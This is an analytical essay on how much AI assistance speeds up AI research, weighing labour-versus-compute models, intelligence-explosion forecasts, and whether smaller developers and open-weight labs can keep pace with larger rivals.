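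The sevenfold ratio is large because the old rate was close to zero, and it does not mean that OpenAI's researchers became seven times as fast. If loss had previously fallen by 0.05 a year, the same recent progress would be only about three times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later stages of training. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

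The break might therefore reflect OpenAI fixing a problem rather than AI speeding up its research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power it could not exploit before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If two years of delayed progress arrive along with a third year's normal progress, the pace looks three times as fast even though nobody is working faster. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the one that any alternative must improve on.

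Measurement problems could also exaggerate the break. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, the pieces a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some earlier progress if OpenAI did not correct for it. It could not have caused the sharp fall in 2026, which came two years later. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact, though he considers it possible.

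The Epoch index and METR's own capability index show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests this is because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. A model with a better loss might then gain less from longer reasoning, which would keep its overall score on trend. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

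OpenAI's loss data are therefore good evidence that its pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. Data from 2027 should help distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI was mainly working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is gone, whereas growing help from AI could keep loss falling at the same pace.

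## Why does a large gain in labour give a smaller gain in progress?

AI research needs experiments as well as labour, so making researchers several times faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor. In the ten-day cycle, staff who worked five times as fast still waited four days for each test run.

Suppose a lab can run 100 tests a month and its researchers come up with 100 ideas a month. With AI they come up with 1,000, but the lab can still test only 100. The extra ideas help only if researchers can tell in advance which ones are best. If they pick perfectly, and the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the ideas they test will average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 ideas, that rises to 2.67, so the second tenfold increase adds only about half as much as the first.

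Extra labour keeps its value better if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. If value follows a power law, each tenfold increase in ideas multiplies the value of the tests by the same factor. Greenblatt's rule for the pace of software progress is also a power law, labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. Labour here means serial uplift, so doubling the staff less than doubles it. With compute fixed, 3.5 times the labour doubles the pace. Kwa's basic estimate is that AI help with coding gives a 2.8-fold gain in labour, which would make progress 1.8 times as fast. A tenfold gain would make it 3.5 times as fast.

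### Working backward from doubled progress

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast, asking how much AI must have sped up the researchers.

A model's capability depends on training compute and on compute multipliers, which are better methods that have the same effect as extra training compute. If training compute grows at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose they used to supply two thirds of all progress. For total progress to double, their contribution has to rise from 2/3 to 5/3 of the old total, which is 2.5 times as much. If they used to supply half, their contribution has to triple. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3 for this multiple, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

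Finding better methods takes experiment compute as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. If compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in methods, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because each new compute multiplier takes more work several months into a speed-up than at the start. That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls.

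Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling software progress takes only 3.5 times the labour. Cotra's estimate is much higher partly because it is for doubling all progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs. If methods had to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, Greenblatt's exponents would give 5.3 to 7.4 times the labour. Most of the remaining gap comes from Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

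Two of Cotra's inputs could be too high. On the published evidence, progress may be only 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, methods would have to improve about 1.5 times as fast, which by Greenblatt's rule takes only twice the labour. A twofold serial uplift also seemed the easiest to defend from Anthropic's code output.

Cotra's squaring also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic expanded that compute in step with AI's help, as Tadepalli argues it had reason to, labour would have to rise only 2 to 3 times, before allowing for harder ideas. A tenfold gain in labour is therefore possible only if progress truly doubled and experiment compute grew little beyond its old trend.

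Cotra adds that Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. The formula for effective labour implies that enough people could always match the gain, but with λ between 0.5 and 0.8, a tenfold gain takes 18 to 100 times the staff. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 18,000 to 100,000, all as good as its current ones. The real number is probably higher, because λ tends to fall as a company grows. If even a tenth of the work cannot be shared, Amdahl's law keeps the gain below tenfold, however many people the company hires.

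Cotra's claim therefore seems to be right in practice for a tenfold gain, but it fails for a twofold gain, where 2.4 to 4 times the staff would be enough. A rich company could hire that many people over a few years.

### Three imagined companies

The same question becomes more extreme if AI takes over all of the research. Greenblatt and Lifland approach it by comparing three imaginary companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They measure compute in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

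| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Like the median at a leading AI company | Like the staff of a leading AI company that grew quickly | Like the 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

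NormalCorp stands for a leading AI company a few years from now, and AutomatedCorp for the same company after AI researchers replace its staff. The AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. The companies have different numbers of chips only so that their total compute is equal.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The two companies have the same amount of compute, so the whole difference comes from labour. Greenblatt argues that if losing that much labour makes a company at least ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it at least about ten times faster. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would be 20 times faster.

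Greenblatt's rule gives similar numbers. Having 50 times as long to work and 5 times the staff, with a λ of 0.7, multiplies effective labour by about 154, which makes software progress 16 times as fast. The staff grows 50-fold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, but Greenblatt and Lifland use a λ of about 0.3 because such a large group coordinates less well. That multiplies effective labour by about 162 and again makes progress 16 times as fast, not counting the effect of better researchers.

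The two jumps may differ in other ways. People spend much of a one-week project getting started, so SlowCorp might do badly for a reason that doesn't apply to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to allow for this. The best researchers may also matter more than typical ones. SlowCorp has lost its best people, while AutomatedCorp mostly gains more people at a level that a few at NormalCorp already reach.

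A more serious objection is that companies adapt their research to the amounts of labour and compute they have. NormalCorp has 2,500 chips per researcher, SlowCorp has 625,000 and AutomatedCorp has one. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a farmer with a hundredth of the water gets far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water barely helps. If NormalCorp has already balanced its spending on staff and chips, losing labour could slow its progress much more than gaining labour would speed it up.

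They reply that AI research does not depend on a narrow balance of this kind. By 2025, it used more than ten million times as much compute as it did around 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet appeared, and it kept producing results throughout. Companies also can't simply pay for much faster or better researchers, so nobody chose the present speed and quality of labour as the best value. Researchers who were naturally 50 times slower could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that faster ones would not help.

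This reply is only partly convincing, because compute grew over more than a decade and researchers changed their methods as it did. If SlowCorp had always had so many chips and so few people, it would have automated its searches for good settings and learned to finish large training runs in a day. It would probably still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps less than ten times slower, and by the same logic AutomatedCorp would gain less. AutomatedCorp would also need time to learn to work with one chip per researcher, though researchers who think 50 times as fast might learn quickly.

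### Can labour replace experiments?

Much of this disagreement is about how well extra thought can replace extra tests. A researcher with more time can plan each experiment better, stop hopeless ones early or find a smaller version that answers the same question. The elasticity of substitution σ, which earlier described code and other research work, can also describe labour L and experiment compute C:

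research output = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes Greenblatt's rule. The table shows how much software progress speeds up when labour grows and compute stays the same.

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 time | 1 time | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3.5 times | 12.6 times |
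| 2.58 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times | 41 times |

The value of σ hardly matters while AI only doubles researchers' output, unless σ is very low, but it matters a great deal once AI multiplies their output a hundredfold. Results from today's tools are therefore weak evidence of how large the speed-up can get.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with computers will buy much more compute per employee. In this model, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. The data run from 2014 to 2024 but include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

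The estimate of σ is 2.58 with one version of the model and −0.10 with the other. σ cannot be negative in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So, depending on the version, the same companies' records suggest either that labour can readily replace compute or that it cannot replace compute at all.

The versions differ because they measure compute differently. The 2.58 comes from counting raw computing power, which became far cheaper relative to wages. Companies then spent a larger share of their budgets on compute, as one would expect if compute can replace labour.

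The −0.10 comes from counting near-frontier experiments, which are tests on models about as large as the leading ones. Those models grew so quickly that the price of a test rose faster than wages, even though computing power got cheaper. Companies nevertheless increased the share of their spending that went to these tests, as we would expect if researchers cannot do without them.

It's unclear which version is right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the version that uses raw computing power, but if that version were correct, allowing for the size of the leading models should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. The data on experiments are especially weak. They had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier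 experiments a company could run never changed, which they admit could make the estimate badly wrong.

Both estimates also use wages as the cost of labour. In a fast-growing company, the time it takes to train and manage newcomers may limit hiring more than wages do. Such a company could buy more computers because it cannot take on more people, and this would look like a response to wages. Some of the computers may also have been for serving customers.

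A σ near zero is also hard to believe because compute has grown far faster than the number of researchers since 2012. If each researcher needed a fixed amount of compute, most of that growth would have gone to waste, and labour would be the scarce input. Extra labour would then bring large gains until it caught up with the compute.

### What AI researchers expected

People who run such experiments estimate that the gain from abundant labour is well above zero, but mostly below what Greenblatt's rule implies. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. Labour would increase 900-fold, while compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

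| Researcher | Speed-up over the next 3 to 5 years of normal progress | Speed-up over 10 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | No estimate |
| 3 | No estimate | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 times | 5 to 10 times |

Under Greenblatt's rule, with a λ of 0.5 to 0.8, software progress in this scenario would be 17 to 29 times as fast. If methods supply two thirds of all progress, total progress would be about 11 to 20 times as fast. Only researcher 3 clearly expected a speedup that large.

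Most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said that their company already had a backlog of tests waiting for computers. They disagreed about how much careful thought could save. For example, their estimates of how much sooner experiments would finish if none ever had a bug ranged from 5% to five times. They differed partly because they defined "bug" differently. One researcher included experiments that ran perfectly but answered a misguided question, and thought that avoiding those would save a great deal.

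They also disagreed about whether small tests can replace large ones. Small tests take more time to code than to run, so cheap labour would make many more of them possible. But one researcher pointed out that some methods work only on large models. For instance, training on people's ratings of a model's answers may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3.

Another thought that the value of experiments follows a power law, so better choices would keep adding value for longer than under a bell curve. One raised a concern similar to Brooks's, that the copies might create work for each other by having to review each other's code.

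The interviews took place in March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, and the interviewers found all five researchers through their own contacts. The answers are best read as informed guesses about where the limits are. They show that estimates from people close to the work can differ more than tenfold for the same scenario.

### When a speed-up compounds and when it fades

A one-time gain in labour does not speed up progress for good. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard model from the economics of growth, in which:

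growth rate of technology ∝ (research effort)^λ / (level of technology)^β

Here λ accounts for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. Under this rule, progress stays steady only if research effort keeps growing.

Suppose λ is 1 and a lab's research effort doubles every year, which is just enough to keep progress at a steady pace. AI then doubles the effort once, on top of its usual growth, but never improves again. Progress is twice as fast at first, but only 1.33 times its original pace after a year and 1.14 times after two. To keep the doubled pace, the lab would have to quadruple its effort every year. A developer that buys an AI tool and never gets a better one should expect its speedup to fade in a similar way, and so should one that makes a single large round of hires.

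AI differs from a one-time increase in staff because the research can improve the AI that does it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this feedback is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas when the amount of hardware is fixed. The answer depends on how much software improves each time total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if the software becomes more than twice as good, because AI then supplies more new research effort than the next step needs. If the software becomes less than twice as good, each step takes longer than the last.

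Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. Research effort seems to have grown more slowly, so Forethought thinks the feedback is probably strong enough. But its analysis applies only once AI can do every part of the research.

Tadepalli's model also covers the years before that point. It separates improvements in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, which is how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Improving efficiency alone gives the lab more and more AI workers for the same tasks, while people remain the bottleneck for the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks but has to spread the same computing power across them.

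Many earlier models assume that having more researchers can make up for having less skilled ones. As Tadepalli points out, these models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. The formula for effective labour has the same flaw. Past a certain point, a developer may have to hire better people rather than more people.

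Progress accelerates in this model only if the returns to capability and efficiency are both above 1. From recent trends, Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated in 49% of simulations that used plausible values. Better data on how fast efficiency improves would reduce this uncertainty most, because progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest.

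Even with an efficiency return of 1.07, an explosion would build slowly. In the long run, each doubling of total research effort would raise the growth rate by only about 5% (2^0.07 ≈ 1.05). With a return of 0.45, each doubling would lower the growth rate by about a third.

These figures leave out experiment compute, so they show whether AI labour can replace human labour, but not whether experiments can keep up with it. In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, which includes compute, abundant AI labour can drive runaway progress if σ is above 1 and ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then run away only if ideas became easier to find as technology improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

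### Forecasts after the METR assessment

METR's estimate led some forecasters to expect rapid compounding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project (which produced the scenario "AI 2027"), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%.

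All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

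| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgment keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Gains reported by staff keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of research that AI does at Anthropic keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| AI's help grows faster with each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

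The forecast does not rest only on AI speeding up its own improvement, because the first four methods don't explicitly model this and still mostly point to 2027. But the methods are less independent than they look, because most use METR's estimate or other data from Anthropic. The full model also gives a later date when it has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026. If progress has sped up by 1.4 times rather than about 2, much of the case for an earlier date disappears.

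The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recently came to a similar view but allows more time. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen in 2027.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50%. Both considered this a fairly small disagreement, but Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

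#### How growth could stay slow

The strongest argument for slower growth is that experiments become the bottleneck as labour becomes abundant. If σ were 0.5, a tenfold gain in labour would double the pace of software progress, and unlimited labour would add only another 12% or so. A company's progress could then roughly double within a year, much as Anthropic's seems to have done, and then level off. Until shortly before that point, the trend that forecasters are extending would look almost the same as if growth were going to continue.

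Forethought answers that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a lab with the same computers can run more experiments. That works if the experiments stay the same size. But as Whitfill and Wu point out, a better algorithm improves the final training run as much as it improves the experiments. If a company uses most of its computers for a single near-frontier experiment before the improvement, it will still use most of them afterward, because it will want to test a more capable model. It can run more experiments only if results from small models predict what will work on large ones.

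Training time also limits progress. A new generation of models can take months to train, and a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast still has to wait for the result. Forethought thinks developers could gradually shorten their training runs, but a shorter run on the same computers uses less compute, so better methods have to make up for the lost compute.

Evidence from inside Anthropic does not yet show such a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted details of the evidence. This counts against a σ so low that progress would already have stalled, but it cannot rule out a value such as 0.7. At that value, ten times the labour would make software progress 2.7 times as fast, and no amount of labour could make it more than about 6.4 times as fast.

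## Can a smaller developer with better AI overtake a larger rival?

A smaller developer can gain on a larger one only if AI helps it more than it helps its rival. If both buy the same tool and it doubles their speed, both improve faster but the smaller one doesn't catch up. A developer's speed-up over its own past is therefore poor evidence of whether it would overtake a rival.

AI tools that both companies use can still help one more than the other. Under Greenblatt's rule they help both equally, because doubling labour makes software progress 1.46 times as fast however much compute a company has. But if labour is a poor substitute for experiments, the company with more compute per researcher gains more. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling labour makes progress 1.38 times as fast at a company where labour and compute are initially balanced, and 1.75 times as fast at one with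 five times the compute. In that case, a tool that everyone can buy would widen the richer company's lead.

### Where an advantage could come from

Companies that build AI models can use them before anyone else. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that these companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones, and guesses that they run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. Mink adds in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that early access gives researchers time to work out how best to use a new model.

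Suppose a company's newest model gives it a serial uplift of 2, while its rivals wait three months for access and meanwhile use one that gives 1.5. By Greenblatt's rule, the company's software progress is 1.17 times as fast during the wait, which puts it about two weeks further ahead. If this happens with four models a year, the lead grows by two months a year. That works against most small developers, because they buy their AI from the leaders. They may not have to wait long, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year or less.

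Developers can also use the same tool differently. Johnston and colleagues found that almost everyone at OpenAI used its Codex agent, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 95% of active users inside OpenAI use plugins each week, compared with 21% at what it calls frontier firms and 9% at typical firms. Plugins package instructions and connections to company data for a particular kind of work. OpenAI sells these tools, and the figures don't show that people who use plugins work faster. If they do, both a small company and its larger rival could close this gap fairly cheaply.

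A small company may also decide faster. Suppose two firms both have the AI tool from the ten-day example, so each change takes one day to code and four to run. If the small firm reviews a result in one day and the large one needs four, their cycles take six and nine days, which makes the small firm 1.5 times as fast. The parallelisation exponent λ already accounts for some of this advantage, since slow approvals are one reason large teams lose efficiency. Counting the full advantage separately would therefore overstate the small firm's speed.

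Compute is the hardest advantage to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes it as the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. Leading companies can also use their compute to run more copies of the best AI for their own research, which Epoch AI thinks could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same. A company with more compute will therefore often have better AI help too, so a small developer with better AI than its larger rival may be unusual.

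### Two hundred people against a thousand

Suppose such a developer exists anyway. Firm A has 200 staff and a serial uplift of 3, while firm B has 1,000 staff, equally skilled, and a serial uplift of 1.5. A's people work twice as fast, but B has five times as many of them:

A's effective labour / B's effective labour = (3/1.5) × (200/1,000)^λ = 2 × 0.2^λ

| λ | A's effective labour compared with B's | A's pace with equal compute | A's pace if B has five times the compute |
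|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.45 times | 1.23 times | 0.59 times |
| 0.4 | 1.05 times | 1.03 times | 0.50 times |
| 0.5 | 0.89 times | 0.94 times | 0.46 times |
| 0.7 | 0.65 times | 0.79 times | 0.38 times |
| 0.8 | 0.55 times | 0.72 times | 0.35 times |

The last two columns show A's software progress compared with B's under Greenblatt's rule. The firms have equal effective labour when λ is about 0.43 (ln 2/ln 5).

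For a developer with a long list of things to build, the most reasonable range for λ was 0.5 to 0.8, which would leave A behind. For a single product, it was 0.2 or less, which would put A ahead. So A should do best in a race to finish one product, and B should do best where success depends on trying many ideas. Improving an AI model seems closer to the second case, since much of the work consists of separate experiments.

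If B also has five times the compute, A is slower than B at every value of λ in the table. To match B's pace while B's serial uplift stayed at 1.5, A would need an uplift of about 11 at λ = 0.4 and about 17 at λ = 0.7. Five times the compute is a natural assumption for a developer with five times the staff, because it gives both developers the same compute per researcher.

Even a faster developer can take years to catch up. Suppose A has the same compute as B but starts six months behind. A would need about 18 years to draw level at λ = 0.4 and a little over two years at λ = 0.2. The shorter time is possible only if B doesn't improve its own use of AI. If B raised its uplift from 1.5 to 2, A's pace at λ = 0.2 would fall from 1.23 times B's to about 1.05.

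The same formula can be used to test Anthropic's suggestion that agents increasingly let 100 people match a company ten times their size. If the larger company doesn't use AI and λ is between 0.5 and 0.8, the 100 people would need a serial uplift of 3.2 to 6.3. An uplift of 2, the easiest to defend from Anthropic's own code output, would let them do the work of 240 to 400 people without AI.

### What the AI costs

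OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would come to $600,000. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. If benefits, equipment and management add 30%, a junior researcher costs about $455,000 a year at the American companies and $195,000 at DeepSeek, using the middle of its pay range.

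| | OpenAI or Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost of a junior researcher | $455,000 | $195,000 |
| The same researcher with $600,000 of AI | $1,055,000 | $795,000 |
| Researchers without AI for the same money | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Serial uplift at which AI and hiring are equally good (λ from 0.5 to 0.8) | 1.5 to 2.0 | 2.0 to 3.1 |

With an uplift of 2, AI is at least as good value as hiring for the American companies. Where researchers cost as little as they do at DeepSeek, AI is no better value than hiring, and probably worse. For a star researcher paid $30 million a year, roughly the top of the market according to Epoch AI, an uplift of 1.02 would cover the cost of the AI. Experiment compute does not change the comparison much, because a researcher who works twice as fast needs more of it, just as a second researcher would.

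Many developers could also pay less than these prices. DeepSeek, for example, can run its own models. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) listed an open model that cost 30% as much as Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower on a widely used index. If it needed no more text to do the same work, the $600,000 would fall to $180,000, and the uplift needed at DeepSeek's wages would fall to between 1.4 and 1.7. The saving may be larger for many routine tasks. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models can do them for as little as a fiftieth of the cost (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

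A company with few staff can still have a very large budget. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes the AI bill of Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw. A year at $1.3 million a month would pay for 34 junior researchers at the American rate. Flat-rate subscriptions are far cheaper, and OpenAI has let OpenClaw users run agents for $23 a month. But a small developer can't count on those prices lasting, because Anthropic stopped its subscribers from using such software when heavy agent use cost too much to serve at a flat rate.

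### Have developers with less compute kept up?

The best real test comes from companies that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of these companies are Chinese and have far less compute than the leaders. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as the open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights came out. Most of the release months below come from *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026).

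| Model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by December 3. If Moonshot takes four months to release its next model, the average lag over that time will be about 124 days. This is close to the four-month average that Epoch AI, using a different index, reports for the period since January 2026.

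Open models have lagged further behind on some tests. *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 for questions about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they can see. This may also explain why two claims in 2026 seemed to conflict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later, as Axios reported, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leaders on key benchmarks. Epoch AI's October figure for cybersecurity still falls within Amodei's range.

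#### Keeping pace by copying

The lag is surprisingly short for developers with so little compute. By Greenblatt's rule, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute and equal effective labour would improve its methods only 0.35 times as fast as the leader, so it would fall almost eight months further behind every year. To keep up through its own research, it would need 6.6 times the leader's effective labour, or 11 to 43 times the staff. It seems very unlikely that any of these companies has that many researchers.

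Copying explains the record much better. A company that reproduces each of the leader's advances after a fixed delay moves at the leader's speed, no matter how small its staff is. Epoch AI notes that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, which alone would account for most of a four-month lag.

Companies can copy each other's advances because researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and published results show others what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with limited public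 information.

A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, far more than the roughly 4 billion that were enough to pass much of DeepSeek-R1's skill to smaller models. Distillation saves more when the goal is narrow. On one set of maths problems, it replaced more than 99% of the pretraining compute, but Epoch AI guesses that over a broad range of abilities it makes up for only part of a tenfold gap. A small developer that needs one narrow skill could therefore compete with much larger ones.

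Copying helps a follower stay close, but the follower has to find something new to get ahead. Epoch AI acknowledges that a shortage of compute pushes companies such as DeepSeek toward efficient methods. But the most important inventions, including modern language models and reasoning models, came mostly from companies with a lot of compute. Those companies can also copy from open models, and they can make distillation harder by keeping their strongest models private.

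#### Is the gap closing?

Moonshot's lag of 64 days in November was about half DeepSeek's 130 in January 2025, but the gap in ability may have shrunk much less. If the leader now improves 1.4 to 2 times as fast, as Anthropic seems to, 64 days cover as much progress as 90 to 128 days did at the old pace. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

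Mozilla's figures are more favourable to open models. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a person would need, and found that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic puts the doubling time at the frontier at roughly four months, which would mean open models are improving only slightly faster.

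Knowing how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability also does not show when the follower will catch up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward lag from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Moonshot could be 93 days behind by the backward measure and still need much longer to reach 368.

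#### Company size and staff size

None of these lag estimates includes the number of researchers, so they show whether a developer can keep up with little compute, not with few people. Comparing total headcounts would not solve this, since most employees at Amazon, one of the world's largest employers, do not work on AI. Even researcher counts may not be comparable, because OpenAI's includes managers and infrastructure staff.

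Still, the larger company does not always win. Moonshot, a startup, was much closer to the frontier than Amazon was with Ergo. Anthropic led Raschka's index in December, ahead of Google, a far larger company. METR found a speed-up from AI of about two times at Anthropic, while Google DeepMind reported none as of October, but this difference may not explain Anthropic's lead. Anthropic is small only in comparison with Google as a whole, has a great deal of compute, and may have concentrated more of its people on the tasks in the index.

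### Why do AI companies still hire researchers?

AI companies still compete for people. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the companies with the most compute often poach researchers from other labs, and Meta had been hiring heavily for its Superintelligence Labs. At first sight, this suggests that the companies do not believe AI can substitute for hiring more staff.

But useful AI can make an extra researcher more valuable. In the formula s × n^λ, a 1% increase in staff (n) adds about λ% to effective labour, whatever the speedup from AI (s). If AI doubles everyone's speed, it also doubles what the next person adds. A company should then want to hire more people at the same wage, at least until agents can do the whole job or there isn't enough compute for the new people. So a company that keeps hiring may still be gaining a lot from AI.

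Hiring is weak evidence that bigger teams are faster, because companies may hire to serve more customers or to keep good people away from rivals. The highest salaries have even less to do with team size. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on experiments. Someone whose choices make those experiments 3% more valuable is worth $30 million a year, but a hundred people with ordinary judgment might not improve the choices at all.

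Junior pay may be more informative, because agents do best on the well-defined tasks that companies usually give to junior staff. If agents could already replace a junior researcher, companies would find it hard to justify paying one $350,000, except to train future senior staff. However, that figure dates from April or earlier, and the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished unaided doubled between March and October.
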